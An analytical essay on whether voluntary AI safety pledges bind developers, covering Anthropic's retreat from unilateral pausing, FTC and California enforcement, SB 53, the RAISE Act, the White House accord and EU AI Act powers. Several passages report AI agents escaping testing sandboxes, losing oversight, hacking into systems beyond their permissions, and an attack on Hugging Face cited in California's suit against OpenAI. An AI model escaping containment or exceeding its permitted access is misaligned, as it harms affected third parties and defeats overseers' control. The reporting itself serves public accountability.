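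The seven Seoul signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67. This is weak evidence for pledges, because nearly all of the gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had frameworks before they signed. The other four signatories average 0.80, barely above the non-signatories. Alibaba did not sign at Seoul but scored higher than the signatories xAI and Mistral.

The pattern is similar for frameworks. Five of the seven signatories in the index have one, and neither non-signatory does. But both non-signatories are Chinese, and none of the three Chinese companies that signed had published a framework by late 2025, so signing seems to have made no visible difference within China. These comparisons are weak evidence because the sample includes only two non-signatories.

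Like Wang and colleagues, the institute behind the index relied mostly on what companies disclose and could not verify it. Many of the index's indicators, such as how a model performs on safety tests, are unrelated to promises. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, so companies lose marks partly for disagreeing with the institute. The overall grades are best read as informed opinion about how careful each company is. The index's finding on promises to pause is more useful here.

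### The retreat from pausing alone

Most frameworks contain some version of the Seoul promise to halt a model that is too dangerous. In December 2025, METR found that eight of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting development and nine set conditions for halting deployment. Microsoft, for instance, promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce.

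The Future of Life Institute says that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's case is the clearest because the company published both versions of its pledge and explained the change at length.

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025), described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Under the policy, if a model needed a higher standard of security and Anthropic could not provide it, even by interim measures, the company would delete the model's weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the standard was in place.

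Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stronger safeguards are mostly among the recommendations, and of these Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out when the company will still hold back a highly capable model, and the answer depends on its competitors:

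| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors at the same level have strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
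| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could help a small team make a biological weapon, and believes it is a year ahead of everyone else. If its safeguards are inadequate, it must wait. Four months later it learns that a careless rival will have a similar model within weeks. Its promise to wait no longer applies because it has lost its lead, even though the model is as dangerous as before. Anthropic would still have to maintain its existing protections against misuse, which version 3.0 did not lower. It would also judge for itself whether it had a lead, and according to the appendix, it will often have to decide on poor information.

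Anthropic's main reason was that a careful developer that pauses alone falls behind careless ones and loses the ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It added that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness, and that some of the safeguards it had envisaged might be impossible for one company to build, such as security that could withstand the best-resourced state hackers.

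Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The head of Google DeepMind had also expressed doubt that any one company could slow down without help from regulators.

These are serious reasons, but almost all of them were foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic already had competitors and already expected that it could not meet the highest standards alone. Hobbes held that a reason which did not stop someone from promising cannot excuse him from performing, and that rule would count against the company here. Its best answer is that it never promised as much as people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a longer post by someone who had pushed for the change, pointed out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers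 did not adopt similar ones. The post also conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

The change may also have broken the Seoul pledge. Anthropic published its new approach and its reasons, as the Seoul text requires. But signatories also promised not to develop a dangerous model, and the text that AGORA reproduces makes no exception for cases where rivals are less careful.

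Retreating openly from a commitment has some merit. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that officially breaking a commitment now shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold, since the finding could have forced it to stop. This danger was real by 10 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) judged that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

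Anthropic also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, submit some of these reports to outside reviewers, and hire a third party about once a year to check whether it had followed its own procedures. These new promises are easier for outsiders to verify than a promise to pause, and much easier to keep. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added explicit confirmation that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.4, from July, still included the appendix on competitors.

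The other three companies' changes are harder to judge because much of the evidence is the reviewers' own reading of the frameworks. One reviewer for the index noted that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. The framework quoted by METR in December 2025 still included an instruction to halt development at the most dangerous level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.

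Google DeepMind's framework, in the version METR quoted, lets the company treat its protection of a dangerous model's weights as adequate if it matches the protection others give similar models. DeepMind could therefore guard its weights badly if every rival did. Meta had promised in its framework to stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk, but the index's reviewers judged that it had since backslid. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board".

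No developer is known to have reached the point at which one of these pledges would have required it to stop for long while a rival carried on. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation had not yet arisen. The evidence instead shows companies rewriting their pledges when they saw the pressure coming. This is arguably worse than breaking a pledge under pressure for anyone who hoped to rely on it, because a pledge that the developer may rewrite gives no protection in the one case it was written for. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since said that they would support a pause if other leading companies joined it.

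### Whether unenforced pledges are empty

A sceptic could conclude that these promises are publicity, because companies kept the easy parts, published frameworks that nobody can hold them to, and withdrew the demanding part before it was due. Wang and colleagues warned that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing.

Anthropic has at least partly kept a promise of this kind. It says its policy led it to develop filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on the stricter set of safeguards in May 2025, as the policy required. This is the company's own account, but the safeguards exist and users run into them. That same month, however, as the security standard came into force, Anthropic narrowed it to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, explaining that theft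 by insiders mattered little to the risks in question.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late, among other minor lapses. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The admission is to its credit and suggests that someone at the company was tracking compliance. But a regulator would be unlikely to let a company report a breach, judge it harmless and double the time limit in the same document.

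The better defence of voluntary pledges is that they create practices that law later adopts. Some people at Seoul hoped for this. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the pledges would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. Anthropic claims that voluntary frameworks, including its own, helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code.

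The claim is self-interested but plausible. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, two years before California passed SB 53, which requires a document with much the same parts. Legislators could demand such a document knowing that a dozen companies had already written one. Laws now seem to be shaping the frameworks as well. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

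California's legislators, however, adopted the document without the promise to stop. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but does not itself forbid release if the safeguards are inadequate. Signatories to the EU's stricter code commit to proceeding with a model only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, though they set the criteria themselves.

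## How a public promise becomes a legal duty

No court has enforced the White House pledges of 2023, but they may still have had legal force, because a company's public statements can create duties it never meant to take on. A court may treat a promise as part of a contract, or hold the company to it because someone relied on it. A consumer-protection agency can sue if the promise misled people. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

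### Contract

A contract needs terms definite enough for a court to apply. It also needs consideration, which is what each side gives in exchange. Pledges to governments usually lack consideration. For example, the White House promised nothing in return for the eight commitments that companies signed in 2023.

A promise to the public can become a contract if it requires something in return. In 1892 the English Court of Appeal held the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company to an advertisement offering £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler as directed. Louisa Carlill had used one and caught influenza. The company called the offer mere puff, but it had also advertised that it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity, and the judges concluded that the offer was serious.

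A developer that offers $20,000 to anyone who finds a certain flaw in its model is in the same position, and a researcher who finds the flaw can sue for the money. A pledge to test models for dangerous abilities is different because the developer isn't asking readers to do anything.

Customers can get round this by writing the pledge into their own contracts. If a hospital's contract with Tarn, the imaginary developer from earlier, requires thirty days of biological testing, the hospital can sue when Tarn tests for only ten. It would have to prove the term, the breach and its own loss. But if the model works well on the ward, the hospital has lost almost nothing, however dangerous the model is to everyone else, so the damages would be tiny. The hospital could ask a judge to order the tests, though courts generally prefer to award money. People outside the contract usually cannot sue.

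### Reliance

Someone who relied on a promise can sometimes enforce it even if they gave nothing in exchange. American courts call this promissory estoppel. The claimant must show that the promise was clear, that the promisor should have expected people to act on it, and that the claimant did act on it. The court must also find that refusing to enforce the promise would be unjust.

In 1982 Dan Cohen, a political consultant in Minnesota, gave reporters damaging court records about a candidate after they promised not to name him as their source. Their editors named him anyway, and he lost his job. The state's Supreme Court found no contract, but in 1992 it upheld his $200,000 award because he had relied on the promise.

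A safety pledge rarely has a claimant like Dan Cohen, who relied on a promise and was harmed when it was broken. The public did nothing differently because of the Seoul pledges, so it cannot show reliance. A rival that held back its own model for thirty days because Tarn had promised to do the same could at least point to lost sales. Tarn would reply that no sensible company would risk $200 million on a competitor's blog post, and a court might well agree.

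Even a successful claimant may recover only the losses they suffered by relying on the promise. English law is stricter and generally lets people use promissory estoppel to defend against a claim but not to bring one.

### Deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can sue over a deceptive statement without a contract and without finding a customer who lost money. Under the policy it adopted in 1983, it has to show three things:

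1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
2. It was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

If Tarn tests for ten days while its website still promises thirty, the FTC can easily show the first two, because no reasonable reader takes "thirty days" to mean ten. It can show the third if Tarn's customers are hospitals that would have cancelled if they had known. If they are advertisers who don't care about biology, the FTC would have to rely on its presumption that express claims and claims about safety are material, which Tarn could try to rebut. The test is poorly suited to catastrophic risks, since the people a biological weapon would kill may never have been customers.

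Vague wording gives a company some protection, but less than it might expect. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”*, the law firm Kelley Drye's comment on the 2023 pledges, argued that the FTC could enforce them because it considers the net impression on an ordinary reader, including what a statement implies. The FTC has already sued companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, such as the Safe Harbor programme for moving Europeans' data to the United States. The comment acknowledged that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have seldom tested the theory.

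A company can also withdraw a promise before breaking it. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, with unfairly applying a looser privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one. But Gateway already held its customers' data when it changed the policy. If Tarn deletes its pledge the day before it releases an untested model, customers who read the new policy before buying have little basis for a complaint.

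The FTC usually responds to a first offence with an order and no fine. *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a Supreme Court decision, also made it harder for the agency to recover customers' money. The order still matters, because breaking it can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid no fine when it settled with the FTC over its privacy promises in 2012, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. A frontier developer might similarly pay little for its first broken promise.

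Only the FTC can sue under its own statute, but the states have very similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under its version on 1 June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### The FTC's investigation

On 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the inquiry covered alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. The agency had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic,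 OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

In October the FTC sent both companies civil subpoenas, which are compulsory demands for information. The subpoenas covered security incidents, safeguards and some marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Although a subpoena is not an accusation, the request for marketing material suggests a deception inquiry, in which the FTC would need to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

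The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which is setting deadlines under the accord. He may be reluctant to sue over an agreement that his colleagues manage. But according to the newsletter AI Central, he has publicly called the developers' safety campaign a way to lock out competitors, so he is unlikely to be lenient out of sympathy for them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

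California went further on 16 November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls. The suit followed the attack on Hugging Face but also covers other incidents. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta makes one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that harms a whole community. The public nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise.

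The competition claim rests partly on OpenAI's own assurances. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. He says OpenAI also misled the public by repeatedly claiming that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) strong enough to hold them. He alleges that OpenAI actually broke its own internal policies, missed signs for weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

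California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But courts can also count each misleading message, or each person who received one, as a violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at only $1,250 per violation.

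The state is also asking for OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and for an injunction. The injunction could matter most, because it would put OpenAI's testing under a judge's order.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found. He said the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

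This may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its rivals, but it is a poor answer to the charge of deception, since other companies' failures do not make OpenAI's statements true. A better argument is that nobody chose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI seals its sandboxes. Even that might not be enough, because a California attorney general needs to show only that the statements were likely to deceive the public, not that anyone relied on them. No court has ruled on this yet.

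The complaint's title page cites the competition and nuisance statutes but not SB 53. The complaint also seeks the competition law's $2,500 penalty, far below SB 53's maximum. SB 53 could still come into the case, because the competition law covers "unlawful" practices, which can include breaches of other statutes. Bonta may have preferred the older law because it reaches any misleading business statement, while SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk and developers' compliance with their frameworks, and might not cover an assurance about sandboxes.

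### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 removes most of the difficulties described so far. The state needs to show that a large frontier developer published a framework and did not follow it, but does not need to prove consideration, reliance or that a customer was misled. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach.

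| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Reporting a serious safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
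| Who can seek the penalty | The attorney general | The attorney general |

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them in good faith and with good reason. New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill, with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated it down to something close to California's law.

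The fines are small for companies of this size. Waiting thirty days would have cost Tarn $200 million, so a single $1 million penalty would not have made it wait. A finding that Tarn broke the law might be a stronger deterrent if it frightened customers or investors.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at this rating against a model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it judged this model could not. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*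 that OpenAI conceded its wording was "ambiguous".

OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of autonomy and relied on indirect tests. So it had written the rule, interpreted it and judged the evidence. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and SB 53 would be stronger with a similar rule. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) argued that letting a company exploit its own vague drafting would defeat the statute's purpose. Bonta's office would not say whether it was investigating.

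A developer may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Nolan that this made the standard very low, because a developer can choose a plan and change it as needed, and must only avoid breaking it or lying about it. SB 53 would therefore punish a developer that secretly broke a promise to pause, but not one that openly dropped the promise first, as Anthropic did.

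### The wording of the White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is much shorter than any of these statutes, at 308 words by AI Central's count. President Trump signed it with the leaders of the six companies. It sets out four "layers of controls and audits": internal controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest.

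The signatories used weak verbs, writing that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who had negotiated national-security agreements with companies said that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can prove such a statement false. The official would have written "will" or "shall", and found "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) were firmer in places. The first item opens with "Commit to" and calls for red-teaming, though Kelley Drye noted that the pledges also used looser words such as "developing" and "prioritizing". The companies meant the pledges to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so a company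 might now argue that they have lapsed.

The accord cannot be enforced as a contract, because the government promised nothing in return and the text contains no penalty. AI Central added that every signatory already had all four layers in some form, and that the companies had spent September publicly asking for stricter rules than these. It suspected them of drafting the law they would like to be governed by, because the accord suggests that Congress might later codify the same steps.

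Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also defended it, arguing that a public promise gives the FTC something to enforce while leaving companies free to choose their auditors and adapt their methods. Cato overstated the text by writing that the companies "must" do these things. It also asked who would decide whether controls were "robust", and what would happen to a new developer that never signed.

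Cato has the stronger argument on deception. Near the end of the accord, the signatories dropped "should" and wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". They also wrote that the four layers would give customers confidence, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The FTC could use the statement about customer confidence to show that the promise was material, since the companies expected customers to care.

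The task force has since given the companies until 31 December 2026 to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators, and until 31 January 2027 to have controls and board committees, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. A company that still has no evaluator in January but keeps advertising that it signed will be easier to sue than it was in September. It is less certain that anyone in Washington would sue. Trump left the FTC out of his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

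### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December 2026, several developers signed another document, the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that works on relations with the United States, drafted the ten principles. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. Microsoft had stayed out of the White House accord.

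The companies promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. LaCasse reported that it was unclear whether the principles bind anyone. The principles go further than the accord, since a company can hire an auditor and still build a dangerous model. But they would be harder to enforce, because two honest experts could disagree about whether a model is safe by design, whereas an outsider can find out whether a company has an auditor.

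The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 draws a similar line. A business that tells consumers it is bound by a code of conduct can be acting misleadingly if it breaks the code, but only where the broken commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. The promise of an external auditor could pass that test if it were worded with "will". Most of the Dumfries principles that LaCasse described would fail it.

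### A clause that a court could apply

The accord's third layer asks each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls work as intended. Its authors left open when the audit should happen, what counts as independent, and who sees the result. A contract might put it this way:

> By 31 December 2026, and once every calendar year after that, the Company shall hire an auditor that earned less than 5% of its income from the Company in the previous two years. The auditor shall test whether each control listed in Schedule A worked as described there on every frontier model the Company trained that year. The Company shall publish the auditor's findings within 30 days of receiving them, except passages that the auditor certifies would help an attacker. The Company shall pay the Department of Commerce $500,000 for each day it publishes late.

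A judge could apply this clause without knowing much about AI, because most of it depends on dates, accounts and a list. The auditor decides the hard technical question of whether the controls worked. Schedule A would need to be drafted as carefully as the clause, since a company could pass easily by listing only trivial controls.

American courts might not enforce the daily payment. They enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if it is a punishment, and the harm from a late audit report is hard to estimate. The government would also have to give something in exchange, such as classified information about threats to the company's systems. A statute could impose the same duty and payment without either difficulty.

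### The reward for silence

A developer that reads this clause may decide to sign nothing. Deception law punishes false statements, so a company that never promised to test does not violate it by not testing. California could still accuse the company of creating a nuisance, but it could not cite assurances like those quoted in the complaint against OpenAI.

The law can also discourage honest companies from making promises. Suppose a testing pledge brings Tarn $10 million in extra sales but carries a 5% risk of an accidental breach that would cost $300 million. The expected loss from a breach is $15 million, so Tarn would do better to run the tests and keep quiet about them. The public would then have safer models but no promise to hold Tarn to, and couldn't tell Tarn from a rival that tests nothing.

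In 2002 California's Supreme Court allowed a campaigner, Marc Kasky, to sue Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike then withheld its corporate responsibility report for that year, citing the case. It settled in 2003 and resumed publishing in 2005. The lawsuit may have made Nike more careful to tell the truth, but it also left the public with less information for a while.

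The best argument for SB 53 and the RAISE Act is that they make publication compulsory. A large developer in California must publish a framework whether or not it wants to make promises, but it still chooses the content, so the temptation is to promise little. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary document. That is sensible legal practice, but it means that a company can put its most ambitious promises in a document that SB 53's duty to follow the framework may not cover. To prevent this, a legislature would have to set some minimum content itself.

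Developers may also challenge the duty to publish. xAI has sued over a different California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It argues that the state is taking its trade secrets without compensation, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and that forcing it to publish violates its right to free speech. A federal district court denied xAI's request, and the company has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Open Markets Institute has joined a brief defending the law. SB 53 is less vulnerable to the trade-secrets argument because it lets developers redact trade secrets, but a broad ruling on free speech could threaten it too.

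## Laws that reach a developer that has promised nothing

A developer that has promised nothing still has legal duties wherever it sells, because a state can set conditions on what companies sell inside its borders. A toy maker in Shenzhen must meet European safety rules to sell its toys in Spain, even though it never agreed to them. SB 53 applies the same principle to AI in California. The EU's AI Act goes further by covering every company that places a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the European market.

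The Act calls such a company a provider. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a provider can have its headquarters anywhere. A provider that gives its model away to Europeans as part of its business has the same basic duties as one that sells subscriptions.

### What the Act requires and what the code adds

Every provider must document its model for regulators and for companies that build products on it. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because these models may carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples such as biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes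 systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The main attraction of signing the code of practice is predictability, since a signatory knows what the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises model providers) will look for. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act supports the expectation of smaller fines, since it requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

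In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that providers that don't sign the code compare their own measures with the code's, point by point, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. A company with Meta's legal department can handle the extra paperwork.

Staying out of the code may even help a provider in a dispute. The Act requires adequate testing but sets no minimum number of days. If the imaginary developer Tarn had promised nothing and tested for ten days, the Commission would have to show that ten were too few for that model. Signatories have less room to argue this way because the code commits them to more specific measures.

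The table shows how the duties apply to the two best-known outsiders.

| Duty under the AI Act | Who owes it | How xAI can show compliance | How Meta can show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All providers | Its own evidence | Its own evidence |
| Copyright policy | All providers | Its own evidence | Its own evidence |
| Public summary of training content | All providers | The Commission's template | The Commission's template |
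| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Providers of models with systemic risk | The code's safety chapter | Its own evidence |

### Meta and xAI

Meta complained of legal uncertainty and said that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, Outlook Business (2025) reported. Neither company had changed its position by the end of July 2026, according to Soares.

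xAI avoided less than its statement implied. The Act itself requires the copyright policy and the training summary, so xAI escaped only the code's more detailed commitments, such as a contact point for copyright holders' complaints. It is fighting a similar duty in California's courts.

xAI seems to have ignored the European duty for some time, but so did companies that had signed the code. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published a summary of their training data in the required form. Of the five summaries they reviewed from other developers, many of them small open-source projects, only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. OpenAI and Google had signed the whole code, so a signature was a poor guide to whether a company obeyed this part of the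 law. A more likely reason for the missing summaries is that the Commission could not yet punish anyone.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI still can't be enforced against some models. For models that were already on the market on 2 August 2025, the rules become enforceable in August 2027, two years after they started to apply, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 4 both came out before the cut-off. Newer models from either company have no such grace period.

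Other European laws apply to xAI without its consent. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X, the social network in the same group as xAI, after Grok produced manipulated sexual images there. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

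### From a letter to a fine

The Commission's powers took effect in August 2026, six days after the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the duties on model providers, and the power to fine them, already apply. The Omnibus is often described as a postponement of the Act, but the part it postponed concerns high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

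The Commission normally begins enforcement with a request for information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to a lawyers' note on Mondaq. If a provider doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

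If the answers are not good enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it demand the source code, the weights and access to the computers that run the model. The Commission can ask for every level of access the provider's own staff have, and more. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the provider could watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them.

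The Commission can then ask the provider to comply with a particular duty or reduce a systemic risk, and in serious cases to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The provider may offer commitments at this stage, and the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision. A developer that refused every voluntary code can therefore end up legally bound by commitments it proposed under pressure. The Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks those commitments or obtained the decision with misleading information.

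The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing.

The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. In an urgent case, it can impose interim measures before it opens proceedings if it has prima facie evidence of a breach. It specifically mentions preventing a model's release as a use of this power.

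These sanctions are far heavier than California's. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so its largest possible fine for one infringement is around $6 billion, compared with $1 million under SB 53. For a smaller company, the threat to its sales may matter more than the fine. Suppose Tarn has worldwide sales of $4 billion, a quarter of them in the EU. Its largest possible fine would be $120 million, less than the $200 million it would lose by waiting thirty days to test a model. If the fine were the only sanction, Tarn would skip the tests. But if the Commission kept its models off the European market for six months, Tarn would lose about $500 million in sales.

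### The first requests

The best date for the AI Office's first use of these powers is 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in such dealings, gives it in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent the first requests that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, published the following weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

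The Commission sent two sets of questions. One went to developers of advanced models and covered how they prevent people or AI from stealing the model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other concerned copyright and went to companies that had not published their training summaries or had not answered the Commission's informal questions.

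Some reports say more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone. Virkkunen later put the numbers at about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*. "More than 30" is therefore probably the total for both. If so, the group that had skipped the informal talks was closer to 20.

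The Commission has not published a list of recipients. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described these as "simple requests for information" and said talks with all the companies were continuing. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received questions, but she did not mention Meta or xAI. xAI would be an obvious candidate for the copyright questions if it still had no summary by August, but that is a guess.

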